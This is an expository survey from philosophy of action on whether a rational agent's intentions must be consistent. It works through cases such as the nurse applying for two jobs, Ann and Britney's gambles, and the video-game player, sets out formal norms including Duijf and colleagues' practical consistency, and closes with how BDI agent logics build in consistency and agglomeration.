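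Archer prefers to say that Richard intends to *try* to return the books and to *try* to renew them. On his understanding of trying, this does require Richard to pack both the books and the laptop. He compares Richard to Emma, who has $500 to spend on a vase at an auction but stops bidding at $350. She is then no longer trying to buy it, because she has stopped doing something she could do and knows to be necessary. Holton had already objected that Richard doesn't intend merely to try, since there is no obstacle such as a siege of the library, and that if Richard cycled home with the books in his bag, he would not even have tried to return them. Archer replies that a bad memory is an obstacle too, and that people can intend to try something and then forget. This seems right, but the intentions of the man with the tree still need to be conditional, because he doesn't intend to try the chainsaw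 after the crowbar has worked.

### Keeping options open

Ginet's conditions work when the agent knows the order in which he will try things, or what would make him choose one option over another. Ferrero considers a traveller who knows neither yet. He has decided to go to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, held at the same time. He expects to learn later which trip would be better, so for now he makes arrangements for both.

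Ferrero contrasts this traveller with someone who is offered two cookies, wants only one and doesn't care which. She can intend to take one or the other, and she loses nothing if one of them disappears. The traveller intends to keep both trips possible, even if this costs him money. Ferrero calls his intention *pro-tempore disjunctive*, meaning disjunctive for the time being. He intends to pursue both trips until he can tell which is better or has to choose, and then only one. This plan is consistent because the two trips don't exclude each other before that point.

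Ferrero thinks a plan of this kind also explains behaviour better than separate partial intentions. The man with the tree may phone the company at ten because he will be busy fetching the saw at eleven. A partial intention to get the company explains why he phones, but not why he phones at ten, because that intention doesn't involve the saw. The larger plan explains the timing because it includes both the call and the trip for the saw.

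Holton could reply that the man isn't thinking about his whole plan while he is on the phone. Ferrero answers that the man then has an all-out intention to get the company *as one of the options he is still keeping open*. This is very close to a partial intention, because it doesn't commit him to believing that the company will move the tree, and he can have a similar intention about the saw. The remaining disagreement is whether the other options are part of what he intends or he has a special kind of attitude. Ferrero's version has the advantage that it requires the man to keep his overall plan consistent, whereas Holton's weaker norm doesn't require him to fit his partial intentions together.

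### Agglomeration with many intentions

Ferrero and Ginet both hold that a rational agent's intentions should fit together in one consistent plan. Jing Zhu criticised the principle behind this view in *On the Principle of Intention Agglomeration* (2010). *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein, 2016) offers counterexamples. In one, a traveller called Susan has planned how and when to visit each of 20 cathedrals, but then finds that she can afford only 19 tickets. She is sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of one of the cathedrals anyway, so she leaves all 20 plans in place and intends to skip at least one.

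Susan *intends* not to carry out all her plans, whereas the woman with forty plans, discussed earlier, merely believed that she would fail at something. If agglomeration required Susan to intend to visit all 20 cathedrals, that intention would contradict her intention to skip one. One could reply that she only intends to try to visit each cathedral, as Bratman says of the video-game player, but Goldstein finds this less plausible as the number of plans grows. Holton's account doesn't help either, because he explains partial intentions as alternative means to a shared end, and Goldstein sees no end that all of Susan's visits serve.

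A defender of agglomeration can also answer that Susan intends to visit each cathedral *if she can get in*. These intentions are consistent with her belief that one cathedral will be closed to her. Ferrero thinks most ordinary intentions contain unstated conditions like this one.

Goldstein's own solution is that intentions come in degrees. How strongly Susan intends a visit depends on how strongly she is disposed to make it, to look for ways of making it and not to reconsider it. She counts as intending it outright if the degree is high enough. Goldstein argues that the degrees should obey the laws of probability. For example, if Susan is certain to miss exactly one cathedral and is equally likely to miss any of them, she could intend each visit to degree 0.95 and all 20 together to degree 0.

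Under the same laws, the degrees of two incompatible intentions can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both be above 0.5. If an outright intention needs a degree above 0.5, Susan can intend each of her visits, but the video-game player can't intend to hit both targets. On this version of the theory, Bratman is right about the player even though agglomeration fails for Susan.

### Applying for two jobs

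Suppose a nurse applies for a job in Leeds and another in Cardiff. Both start on the same day, so she can take only one. She prepares for both interviews. On Bratman's account, she intends to make both applications and to end up with one of the jobs, but she doesn't yet intend to take either job in particular.

According to McCann, the applicant intends to get the Leeds job and also intends to get the Cardiff job, since she pursues each as seriously as someone who has applied for only one. The intentions conflict but are rational because two applications give her a better chance of finding work. McCann then has to explain why she shouldn't also rent a flat in each city. He could point to the wasted rent, which is a reason against the second flat and not a requirement of consistency. Núñez's norm allows her to intend to get both jobs while she is waiting to hear. Once she has both offers and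 can have either job by accepting it, intending to take the Leeds job would mean losing the Cardiff job, and the norm forbids her to intend both.

On Holton's account, she has two partial intentions that serve the end of finding a new job, and she is rational as long as she doesn't think either application is hopeless. The account fits less well if she wants the Leeds job for the pay and the Cardiff job to be near her mother, because the two jobs may then serve different ends.

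If she prefers Leeds, Ginet's reading is enough. She intends to take the Leeds job if she gets an offer, and otherwise to take the one in Cardiff. If she can't yet tell which she prefers, Ferrero's reading fits better. It explains why she might ask Leeds for another week after receiving its offer, which she would have no reason to do if she had settled on going there. If Leeds refuses and needs an answer before Cardiff has interviewed her, she has to decide whether to accept the Leeds job or turn it down for one she might not be offered.

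## Requiring one action that serves every intention

While the nurse waits to hear from Leeds and Cardiff, she seldom has to choose between them. Updating her CV and practising for interviews help with both applications, although she can take only one job. In *Conflicting intentions*, Duijf, Broersen and Meyer (2018) base a norm they call *practical consistency* on cases like this. Under this norm, an agent's intentions don't have to be jointly achievable, as long as some available action is best for each intention taken separately.

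They accept Bratman's premise that norms for intentions should help intentions guide and coordinate what an agent does, but they deny that intentions must be consistent to do this.

### The model

Duijf and colleagues model a single moment of choice. W is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could still turn out. They treat an action as the set of worlds that remain possible if the agent performs it. Closing a door, for example, leaves only worlds where the door is closed. Every world in W belongs to exactly one of the actions open to the agent. An action whose result is uncertain contains worlds with different results.

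An intention J is the set of worlds in which the agent achieves what she intends. If she intends to buy groceries but hasn't decided how to get to the shop, J includes worlds in which she walks and worlds in which she drives. The model can represent either what is really possible or what the agent believes is possible.

Four requirements on an agent's intentions are easy to state in these terms:

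- *Internal consistency*: the agent could achieve each intention on its own (J ≠ ∅).
- *Mutual consistency*: she could achieve any two of them together (J₁ ∩ J₂ ≠ ∅).
- *Overall consistency*: she could achieve all of them together (J₁ ∩ J₂ ∩ … ∩ Jₙ ≠ ∅).
- *Agglomeration*: the combination J₁ ∩ J₂ ∩ … ∩ Jₙ is itself one of her intentions.

If W contains the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, overall consistency is the same as Bratman's strong consistency. The intentions of the man with three one-hour errands and two free hours satisfy mutual consistency but not overall consistency. Agglomeration is stricter here than in Bratman's modest version, because the agent must actually have the combined intention. If each intention is achievable, agglomeration implies overall consistency, which implies mutual consistency. Duijf and colleagues accept internal consistency and reject the other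 three.

### The best action for one intention

Suppose someone intends to get five dollars. She can take five dollars, gamble for five dollars, or leave with nothing. Taking the money clearly serves her intention best, and gambling serves it better than leaving.

For any intention J, an available action K may guarantee J (K ⊆ J), leave it open whether the agent achieves J, or exclude J (K ∩ J = ∅). Actions that guarantee J *dominate* all the others, and actions that leave J open dominate those that exclude it. An action is *optimal* for J if no other action dominates it. So if the agent can guarantee J, only the actions that guarantee it are optimal. If she can't, every action that gives her some chance of J, however small, is optimal.

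Duijf and colleagues define the ranking behind this with a single condition. K′ is at least as good as K for J when

K ∩ J ≠ ∅ implies K′ ⊆ J.

If K could achieve J, then K′ is certain to achieve it. They chose this rule because it draws on the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing" principle, which few people dispute. The rule compares actions without using probabilities.

An agent's intentions are practically consistent when at least one available action is optimal for all of them. Duijf and colleagues defend this norm by arguing that an intention is an unconditional commitment. On their view, an agent is faithful to an intention only if she takes an action that is optimal for it. She can't weigh one intention against another or settle for a worse chance at one to improve her chance at the other.

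They accept a norm if following it always leaves the agent with an action that is faithful to all her intentions. Practical consistency passes this test almost by definition, and they admit that the result is formally trivial. The test is too easy on its own. It would accept a norm that forbade having more than one intention, since a single achievable intention always has an optimal action. A good norm should also not forbid intentions that work well together. Their two shop cases show that consistency fails both requirements.

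### Ann and the vegetables

Ann goes into a grocery shop with one dollar, which will buy broccoli or cauliflower but not both. The owner offers her a gamble in which she stakes her dollar and gets either both vegetables or nothing. Ann has three intentions: to get broccoli, to get cauliflower, and to get both.

| Ann's action | Broccoli | Cauliflower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy broccoli | Certain | Impossible | Impossible |
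| Gamble | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Buy cauliflower | Impossible | Certain | Impossible |

Ann would achieve all three intentions by winning the gamble, so they are overall consistent. They also satisfy agglomeration, since getting both vegetables is one of her intentions. But buying broccoli is the only optimal action for the first intention, buying cauliflower for the second, and gambling for the third. Whatever she does will therefore be suboptimal for two of her intentions. Duijf and colleagues conclude that consistency is not enough for intentions to guide action together.

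They reply to the possible objection that nobody can intend to win a gamble by arguing that the conflict remains even if Ann drops the intention to get both. She can then guarantee either of her two remaining intentions on its own, and could achieve both by winning, but no action is optimal for both. They also point out that the gamble is only one example of choice under uncertainty, so the objector would have to explain away every case with this structure.

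Bratman has a better answer, because his filter excludes only options that are incompatible with what the agent intends. Buying broccoli would stop Ann from getting cauliflower, and buying cauliflower would stop her from getting broccoli, so the filter excludes both and leaves the gamble. The filter always leaves at least one option when intentions are overall consistent, because there is then a world in which the agent achieves all of them, and the action that contains this world is compatible with each one. Ann's case therefore counts against consistency only if intentions also exclude any action that *might* achieve them when another action certainly would, which is more than Bratman thinks they exclude.

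This stronger assumption looks obvious in the five-dollar example, where the agent has only one intention. Suppose instead that a woman intends to have lunch with her sister and then catch the three o'clock train. If she waited on the platform from noon, she would be certain to be there in time, whereas having lunch leaves a small risk that she will be late. Waiting is then the only optimal action for catching the train, and it makes lunch impossible. Her intentions are practically inconsistent, yet most people would see nothing wrong with her plan.

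### Britney and the prizes

Britney is in a cookie shop where she can gamble. If she does, she is certain to win either a doughnut or a cookie, but not both. If she doesn't, she gets neither. She intends to get the doughnut and also intends to get the cookie.

Britney can't achieve both intentions, so they fail mutual consistency and the two stricter requirements. But gambling is the only thing she can do that might get her either the doughnut or the cookie. It is optimal for both intentions, so she has no difficulty deciding what to do. Duijf and colleagues conclude that intentions don't need to be consistent to guide action, and that it can be rational to have intentions that exclude each other.

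Britney's case doesn't depend on the stronger assumption that Ann's needs. Even Bratman's filter would allow the gamble if Britney applied it to each intention separately. The filter excludes every action only if she must first combine her intentions, and it is hard to see why she must when each one already calls for the gamble. The case also shows why adding conditions to mutual consistency can't save it. The stricter norm might rule out Ann's intentions, but it would also rule out Britney's.

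Núñez's norm also allows Britney's two intentions, because intending to get the cookie wouldn't prevent her from getting the doughnut. It allows the forgetful man to intend to go to both a dinner and a concert at the same hour. Practical consistency forbids this if setting out for either one means missing the other, because no action is then optimal for both intentions.

### Intending a prize or hoping for it

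Perhaps Britney only hopes for each prize and intends only to gamble. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, hold that a person can intend something only if she believes she has control over it. In one of their examples, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 percent chance of losing them with it. By agreeing to the treatment, he intends to have an even chance of saving his teeth but not an even chance of losing them, because he can't control the remaining risk. Similarly, Britney controls whether she gets a prize but not which one.

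The force of this objection depends on how much control an intention requires. If an agent had to be able to guarantee the result, the office robot couldn't intend to deliver its parcel, since even the direct route fails one time in ten. If skill and effort are enough, other examples can replace the gamble. Suppose an actor gives a single audition for two parts in a play and can get either, but not both. She has rehearsed for weeks, and performing as well as she can is her best way to get either part. It is less natural to say that she merely hopes for each.

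Duijf and colleagues also consider the suggestion that Britney should have just one intention, to get a doughnut or a cookie. They agree this would be rational, but reply that her two separate intentions already guide her successfully, so she doesn't need to replace them. They also think a general norm requiring agents to intend that at least one of their intentions succeeds would fail in other cases, but don't work out the argument.

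Their reply shows at most that having two intentions would do Britney no harm. It doesn't show that she has two, because she would gamble in either case. Telling the two descriptions apart would require looking at what else she plans, but the model leaves out planning over time.

Suppose Britney has promised the doughnut to her nephew and the cookie to her niece. Gambling still gives her the best chance of keeping each promise, so her plans are practically consistent. But she knows that she will disappoint one of the children. If she had intended only to win one prize or the other, she would have told them that only one of them would get something. Bratman's argument from coordination concerns this kind of failure. An agent's intentions can all agree about her next action even when other people can't rely on them.

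### Intentions about one's own actions

In both shop cases, the agent doesn't know how her gamble will turn out. Duijf and colleagues prove that without this kind of uncertainty the old and new norms agree. They do so by means of the *own-action condition*, the condition that what an agent intends consists only of her own actions. In the model, J satisfies it when J is the union of some of the actions open to her:

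J = K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₘ

Whether the agent achieves J then depends only on which action she takes. For instance, if Ann intends to close the door, J contains all her ways of closing it but no world in which Bob closes it.

Under this condition, every action either guarantees J or excludes it. Assuming that each intention is achievable, an action is optimal for J exactly when it guarantees J. It follows that a set of such intentions is overall consistent if and only if it is practically consistent. The proof has two parts:

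1. Suppose the intentions are overall consistent. Then some world w belongs to all of them. Let K be the action that contains w. Since each intention is made up of whole actions, any intention that contains w contains all of K. So K guarantees every intention and is optimal for each.
2. Suppose instead that the intentions are practically consistent, so that some action K is optimal for each. Then K guarantees every intention, which means that every world in K belongs to all of them. The intentions are therefore overall consistent.

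This result doesn't apply to Britney's intentions, because she gets the doughnut in only some of the worlds in which she gambles. It doesn't apply to Ann's either. If Ann intended to *buy* broccoli and to *buy* cauliflower, rather than to get them by whatever means, her intentions would satisfy the condition and both norms would forbid the pair.

Khaitovich and Özgün describe a proposal by Beddor and Goldstein that restricts intentions in a similar way. A traveller who can reach the station by bus, by tram or on foot may intend to take the bus or the tram without choosing between them. Under the proposal, an agent's intention must be a union of solutions to the problem of what to do. If these solutions are her available actions, this requirement is the formal own-action condition, and a logic of such intentions can require consistency without cases like Ann's and Britney's arising. Khaitovich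 and Özgün also assume consistency and agglomeration in their own logic, though they acknowledge that agglomeration is disputed.

The formal condition is stricter than its name suggests. The video-game player would hit a difficult target himself, but none of his available actions guarantees a hit, so his intention to hit it fails the condition. The robot's intention to deliver the parcel fails for the same reason. The proof therefore covers only intentions whose success the agent can guarantee by choosing an action.

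### Acting together

The own-action condition matters to Bratman because his account of acting together violates it. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, considers two people walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger walks alongside at the same pace. The companions differ from the stranger partly because each intends *that they walk together*, an intention that concerns the other person's actions as well as one's own.

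Bratman thinks that these intentions are subject to the ordinary norms, and he uses those norms to explain how people coordinate. Suppose two friends intend to go to New York together, but one plans to drive and the other to take the train. If each also intends that their plans fit together, the ordinary norm of consistency gives each a reason to adjust his own plan. Bratman therefore needs no separate norm for groups. The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, treats the intentions of people who act together as a special kind of attitude, so the ordinary norms might not apply to them.

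Duijf and colleagues argue that the consistency requirement doesn't hold for intentions that break the own-action condition, and suggest that Bratman adopt practical consistency instead. But this may be too weak for his purposes. Suppose a man intends that he and a friend sing a duet at a party, and that he and his wife perform a dance. The host has time for only one performance and will choose between them on the night. Turning up is the best thing the man can do for both plans, so practical consistency allows him both intentions. But his friend and his wife may both spend weeks practising, and one of them will have practised for nothing.

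Bratman's answer to another objection also gives him a way to keep the consistency requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains, David Velleman objected that a person can intend only what he takes to be his to settle, whereas what two people do together is partly up to the other person. Bratman replied that someone can intend an outcome that depends on others if he can reasonably predict that they will do their part. Similarly, a person can intend to work on his tan at the beach if he can predict that it will be sunny.

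Suppose one companion on Fifth Avenue is sure that the other will keep walking with him if he keeps walking. In every world he believes possible, they walk together if and only if he keeps walking. If W contains only those worlds, their walking together is formally a union of his own actions, even though he doesn't do it alone. The equivalence result then applies, so the consistency requirement holds for his intention after all. The two norms can differ in what they require only if he is unsure whether his companion will keep walking with him.

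Another way to keep the own-action condition would be to rewrite intentions about a group as intentions about one's own actions. Kirk Ludwig argued in 2016 that "intending that" should be understood as "intending to". A talk abstract in ISOS's *The 12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020) disputes his argument and claims that a person can intend that a group do something without intending to contribute. If so, some intentions about groups can't be rewritten this way.

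### The robot and the choice of decision rule

Each of the office robot's three routes gives it some chance of delivering the parcel and some chance of reaching the charger, but none guarantees either. Under dominance, all three routes are therefore optimal for both tasks, and the robot's intentions are practically consistent.

Duijf and colleagues allow other decision rules in place of dominance. In the expected-utility version, an agent's intentions are practically consistent if one available action maximizes expected utility for each of them. For each intention, success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, so the best action is the one most likely to achieve it. The direct route is best for the parcel and the charger-first route for the charger, so the robot's intentions conflict.

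Ann and Britney get the same verdict under both rules, because their cases depend on only two assumptions. Ann's requires that an agent who can guarantee what she intends must do so. Britney's requires that if only one action could achieve an intention, the agent must take that action. Any rule that satisfies both assumptions will do. Other cases depend on which rule one chooses:

| Case | Overall consistency | Practical consistency: dominance | Practical consistency: expected utility |
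|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Britney | No | Yes | Yes |
| Player with linked video games | No | Yes | No |
| Robot with full map | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot without the middle route | No | Yes | No |

The video-game player can't hit both targets, but playing both games gives him some chance of hitting each, so he can intend both under the dominance version. The expected-utility version rules this out because playing both games isn't the best way to hit either target. If he plays only one game, he has a 0.3 chance of hitting its target. If he plays both, the possible shutdown lowers that chance to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Duijf and colleagues regard McCann's argument as the closest to their own, but only the dominance version supports McCann's view that the player can rationally intend to hit both targets.

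Dominance has the drawback of treating very different chances alike. It counts the direct route as faithful to the intention to charge, even though that route gives the robot only a 0.1 chance of reaching the charger and no chance of completing both tasks. Tiny differences in probability can also change its verdicts. If the office door were certain to be open, the direct route would guarantee the parcel and exclude the charger, and the robot's intentions would conflict, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the door was shut would remove the conflict.

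Ann's dilemma also disappears if there is a slight chance that the till will break down before she can buy either vegetable. Trying to buy broccoli then no longer guarantees that she gets it, so gambling becomes optimal for that intention too. The same goes for cauliflower, which makes gambling optimal for all three of her intentions. Since few actions are completely certain to succeed, the dominance version will seldom rule out intentions that are overall consistent.

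Under the expected-utility version, intentions almost always conflict. The student with chemistry and history exams has the best chance of passing each exam if she spends all her time on it. If she couldn't rationally intend to pass both, most people would be irrational most of the time. The robot would also have to give up one of its intentions, even though the middle route gives it a better than even chance of completing both tasks.

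A rule between these two could count an action as good enough for an intention if it gives the agent at least a certain fraction of her best chance of fulfilling it. If the fraction were two thirds, the middle route would just pass for both tasks, since 0.6 is two thirds of 0.9. But the choice of fraction would need a justification, and the rule would let the robot accept a worse chance at one task for the sake of the other. Duijf and colleagues exclude such compromises because they regard every intention as an unconditional commitment.

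## The view that intentions have no consistency norm of their own

Duijf, Broersen and Meyer replace the consistency requirement with another norm for intentions, but some philosophers think intentions need no such norm. On this second view, a person with conflicting intentions may well have made a mistake, but only by breaking a more basic norm. Niko Kolodny (2008), in *The Myth of Practical Consistency*, looks for the mistake in her reasons for and against each intention. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, looks for it in what she does.

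### Reasons for and against each intention

Kolodny denies that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. The basketball player has reasons to play and reasons to finish his paper, but the conflict between his two intentions isn't a further reason to change them.

Kolodny then has to explain why people with inconsistent intentions usually seem irrational. He argues that their reasons normally count against at least one of the intentions anyway. Suppose the player's paper is due tomorrow and the game is an ordinary weekly one. He has much stronger reasons to write than to play, so he shouldn't intend to play, whatever else he intends. An observer who knows only that he intends both can tell that he has made a mistake but not which intention is wrong, and may conclude that the mistake is in combining them. The player could satisfy the consistency requirement equally well by giving up the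 paper, so the requirement doesn't identify the mistake either.

A sceptic can say that rationality doesn't require consistent intentions, or that it does but we have no reason to be rational in that sense. Núñez reads McCann as taking the first position and Kolodny the second. Kolodny agrees with McCann that trying to do something involves intending to do it, so he thinks the video-game player who sensibly tries for both targets also intends to hit both.

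### Two equally good options

This explanation is harder to apply when neither option is better. To adapt an example of Tenenbaum's, suppose a woman wants to go away for a week in December and thinks Paris and London would be equally good. She has enough reason to intend to go to either city. If she intends to go to both in the same week, she seems to have made a mistake, even though her reasons don't count against either intention taken alone.

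A defender of Kolodny can reply that the second intention would lead her to do things that are wasteful or misleading. If she is going to Paris, she gains nothing by looking for hotels in London, telling a friend there to expect her or buying a second ticket. These effects are reasons not to have both intentions. They explain what is wrong in most real cases, but not in a conflict that lasts only ten minutes and has no bad effects. If the options are equally good, Kolodny has to accept that she had no reason to avoid those ten minutes of inconsistency.

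Bratman answers that she did have a reason, because she couldn't govern herself without a clear position on what to do. Tenenbaum doubts that this could support a requirement. People care about governing themselves and about coordinating with others, but neither aim takes priority over everything else they care about. Such an aim gives someone a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Bratman already allows exceptions to his norm, so he could accept some of this, but the more exceptions he allows, the more his requirement resembles an ordinary strong reason.

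### When coherence norms clash

In *Rationality is not coherence*, Heinzelmann gives another argument for explaining rationality by reasons. Philosophers who accept one coherence norm usually accept several, and she argues that in some situations nobody could satisfy all of them. In the Greek story, Agamemnon believes both that he ought to sacrifice his daughter and that he ought not to. The norm of *enkrasia* requires people to intend whatever they believe they ought to do, provided they think it is up to them. It therefore requires Agamemnon to intend to sacrifice her and to intend not to, while the consistency requirement forbids him to have both intentions.

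The holidaymaker thinks that either trip would do, but Agamemnon believes of each option that, all things considered, he ought to choose it. Heinzelmann reports that John Broome, whose version of these norms she criticises, has agreed that Agamemnon can't be rational while holding both beliefs. She finds this hard to accept, since many philosophers think that a person can rationally believe he faces such a dilemma.

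Even if she is right, a defender of consistency could make an exception to enkrasia instead. For example, enkrasia might not apply to someone who believes both that he ought to do something and that he ought not to. Heinzelmann objects that this would excuse too much. She imagines a woman who believes that she ought to volunteer for Doctors Without Borders, and that she ought not to because she ought to volunteer for Amnesty International. The woman puts off the decision and helps at a dubious local charity that gives its volunteers free cake. She seems irrational because she isn't doing what she believes she ought to do, but the exception would excuse her. This is a good objection to that version of enkrasia, but it gives no reason to think that Agamemnon may rationally intend both to kill his daughter and to spare her.

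### Requirements on actions

Tenenbaum is less sceptical than Kolodny. He accepts requirements of coherence, but thinks they apply to actions and to judgements about what to do. His *minimalism* is the view that intentions for the future create no requirements of their own. If a woman judges that she ought to be in Paris in November, and can get there only by buying a ticket in October, she ought to buy it. Her judgement already explains this, so we don't need to appeal to her intention as well.

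Tenenbaum bases his model of practical incoherence on Anscombe's discussion of the man pumping water. Anscombe remarked that someone contradicts "I'm replenishing the house water-supply" by setting out to make a hole in the pipe. For Tenenbaum, the clearest case of incoherence would be a man who adjusts the pipe with one hand while making holes in it with the other.

If intentions had requirements of their own, we should find them in the period between the holidaymaker's decision to go to Paris and her first action towards going. Before that period, she has only her judgement that she should go somewhere. After it, what she has done, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, may explain why she should carry on. Tenenbaum argues that nothing requires her to stick to Paris during the period. If she switches to London for no reason, her holiday will be just as good.

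A harder case for Tenenbaum is Larry, who can't say whether it would be better to be a professional footballer or a stay-at-home father. He decides on football and spends $200 on equipment, but the next day decides to stay at home instead. He seems foolish for wasting the $200. Tenenbaum points out that Larry could reasonably have chosen to stay at home even if that had cost $200 more from the start. He suspects that people judge Larry harshly because they imagine him switching again and again, at $200 a time. That would ruin him, but it doesn't follow that a single switch is irrational. Similarly, someone who would make a fool of himself by accepting every drink at a party needn't refuse them all.

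### Conflicts that never reach action

Larry changes his mind, so he never has two conflicting intentions at once. Tenenbaum thinks that such intentions are incoherent only if they lead, or threaten to lead, to conflicting actions or to actions that go against the person's own judgement.

The holidaymaker who intends both trips could end up buying two tickets, because people normally act on their intentions unless something interferes. But suppose she is certain to drop one of the trips before she books anything. Whether Tenenbaum can criticise her depends on what it means to "threaten" a conflict. On the first reading, two intentions threaten a conflict if carrying out both would be incoherent. This is true of every pair of conflicting intentions, so Tenenbaum would criticise much the same people as Bratman does and disagree only about why they are at fault. On the second reading, there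 has to be a real chance that she will act on both intentions, so she has done nothing wrong. The second reading fits minimalism better, since on the first she would be at fault for actions she was never going to take.

Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that a person can be irrational about an intention before he has begun any relevant action. Suppose a man intends to run a marathon next spring and knows that entries close tonight, but doesn't intend to enter. He hasn't started training, so he isn't yet doing anything that his failure to enter would undermine. Tenenbaum could reply that knowingly missing the only chance to enter is hard to distinguish from giving up the marathon. If the man judges that he ought to run, that judgement already requires him to enter. If he doesn't judge that he ought to run, he can give up the marathon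 without being irrational, and he should give it up once the deadline has passed, because an intention he can't carry out can only leave him worse off.

Minimalism also covers more plans than it first seems to, because Tenenbaum counts many of them as actions already under way. *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) describes someone who takes a break from baking a cake to listen to the radio. He is still baking during the break, so he tells a friend who calls that he can't help her move house. Similarly, a man can be writing a book on days when he doesn't work on it. If he takes a job that will leave him no time to finish the book, the job conflicts with something he is already doing.

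The only coherence principle in this theory forbids people to pursue incompatible ends, so the theory still has a consistency norm, but it applies to actions. The video-game player is a problem for this norm too. He is already acting, and he knows that he can't hit both targets. If hitting each target is a separate end, the principle forbids a sensible way to play. Tenenbaum could say that the player has only one end, the reward, and pursues it in two ways. Bratman says something very similar about the player's intentions, so the case is no easier for a norm on actions than for a norm on intentions.

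Tenenbaum allows compromises that Duijf and colleagues exclude. He considers a principle sometimes attributed to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, though he doubts that Sidgwick held it, on which a person must do either what is best morally or what is best for herself. Someone with a million dollars could then keep it all or give it all away, but couldn't keep $100 for headphones and give away the rest. Tenenbaum calls this principle "insane". His own basic rule excludes an option only if another is better in both respects. The office robot could therefore take its middle route, because neither of the other routes gives it a better chance at both tasks.

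### Belief without certainty

Carlos Núñez of the University of Vienna thinks it is a mistake to base the consistency requirement on what an agent believes she can do. In *Requirements of intention in light of belief* (2019), he argues that people believe many things without being certain of them, and that relying on such beliefs is sometimes unwise. For example, he believes that his blood type is O positive because he remembers doctors telling him so. If a student asked his blood type for a survey, he would answer "O positive." If a paramedic asked before giving him a transfusion, he should pay $10 for a test, because a mistake would be far more serious even though his belief is the same.

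He argues against the consistency requirement with the example of a doctor whose patient will die without a certain drug. The doctor believes that a dose of half a millilitre or more is lethal, and that a smaller dose wouldn't be enough to save this patient. But she thinks there is a very slight chance that a larger dose would work. If nothing else counts against trying it, she should give the larger dose. She then intends both to save the patient and to give a dose that she believes is lethal. Under the usual requirement she is irrational, although she is doing the most sensible thing she can.

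One might reply that the doctor intends only to *try* to save her patient. Núñez answers a similar objection with the case of a fisherman who believes that he can't reach the shore before a storm but heads for it anyway. The fisherman starts his motor at once, keeps checking his progress and won't stop to catch more fish. He acts as someone who intended to reach the shore would, so Núñez sees no reason to deny that he intends to reach it.

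One could also resist the argument by saying that the doctor doesn't believe the dose is lethal, since she won't rely on that claim. Núñez thinks this makes belief depend too much on what is at stake. On this view, offering someone a bad enough bet on whether he has a head could stop him from believing that he has one, even though his evidence hadn't changed.

Núñez doesn't conclude that consistency is unimportant. He thinks that the norm should concern the possibilities an agent leaves open when she decides what to do, which may include some that she believes won't happen. If O is the set of courses of events that she leaves open, the norm becomes:

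O ∩ I₁ ∩ I₂ ∩ … ∩ Iₙ ≠ ∅

This is Bratman's condition with O in place of B, the set of courses of events compatible with the agent's beliefs. The doctor satisfies it, because she leaves open the possibility that the dose will work. The player with the linked games still violates the norm if he intends to hit both targets, because he knows how the machines work and has no reason to leave open the possibility of hitting both.

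### A norm that sceptics could accept

The player does satisfy the alternative norm that Núñez proposed a year later, which forbids a second intention only if the agent believes that *having* it would prevent her from achieving the first end. But the doctor is also irrational under this norm as it stands, because she believes that if she intends to give the dose, she will give it and the patient will die. Núñez notes that he wrote the norm in terms of belief only for convenience, so it needs the same change as the usual one. The change matters for the player too. If target 1 is easy but he isn't quite certain of hitting it, Núñez thinks it may make sense for him to intend to hit both targets.

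Núñez offers the alternative norm to people who reject the usual one because of cases like the video game. He knows of no case in which someone would have most reason to violate it, so even Kolodny could agree that a rational person always satisfies it. Núñez sets aside cases in which a person gains something just by having an intention, as in Kavka's toxin puzzle, because they would be a problem for any coherence norm.

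Even if sceptics and defenders agreed about all these cases, they would still disagree about why conflicting intentions are a mistake. Defenders think the conflict itself is the mistake, whereas Kolodny thinks the person has failed to respond to her reasons. So Bratman would tell the holidaymaker who intends to go to both Paris and London to give up one of the trips as soon as she notices the conflict, even if she has to toss a coin. Kolodny and Tenenbaum could let her wait, provided that she chooses before keeping both plans leaves her worse off.

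## Agents programmed with explicit intentions

Some machines store their intentions as data, so their designers have to decide what happens when two intentions conflict. A *BDI agent* is a program with explicit data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions, and its design comes largely from Bratman's planning theory. Logicians have described how the beliefs and intentions of an ideal BDI agent should fit together, and the best-known of their logics rule out conflicting intentions. But BDI agents built in practice often have conflicting intentions, because they usually choose a plan for each goal separately.

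### Why the logics exclude conflict

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define intention in terms of beliefs and goals. They treat a possible world as a complete history. The agent considers some histories possible and chooses some of these, and its goals are whatever comes true in every history it has chosen. An intention is roughly a goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has succeeded or can't succeed.

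Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, made intention a basic attitude, on a par with belief and goal. They model possible worlds as trees whose branches represent the actions the agent could take. An agent that is unsure of the facts has several belief trees, one for each way things might be. Each belief tree must contain a smaller goal tree, and each goal tree must contain an intention tree, which leaves out the branches the agent has decided against.

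Both logics represent what the agent has chosen with a single set of worlds. Call this set T, and let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of worlds in which the office robot delivers its parcel and reaches its charger. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the robot intends an outcome exactly when the outcome holds in every world in T. If it intends both outcomes, then T ⊆ I₁ and T ⊆ I₂, and two things follow:

1. The logic requires T to contain at least one world. This world belongs to both I₁ and I₂, so I₁ ∩ I₂ ≠ ∅, and the two intentions can't contradict each other.
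2. Every world in T belongs to both I₁ and I₂, so T ⊆ I₁ ∩ I₂. The robot therefore also intends to do both tasks together, which is agglomeration.

The same reasoning applies to goals in Cohen and Levesque's logic. Philosophers dispute agglomeration, but here it follows from using one set for all the agent's intentions.

Using one set, T, also gives the agent stranger intentions. If it intends to post a letter, it also intends to post it or burn it, because it does one or the other in every world in T. It also intends that one plus one equal two, because that is true in every world. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agent intends every logical truth. They mention a different semantics that would partly solve the problem, but keep the traditional one.

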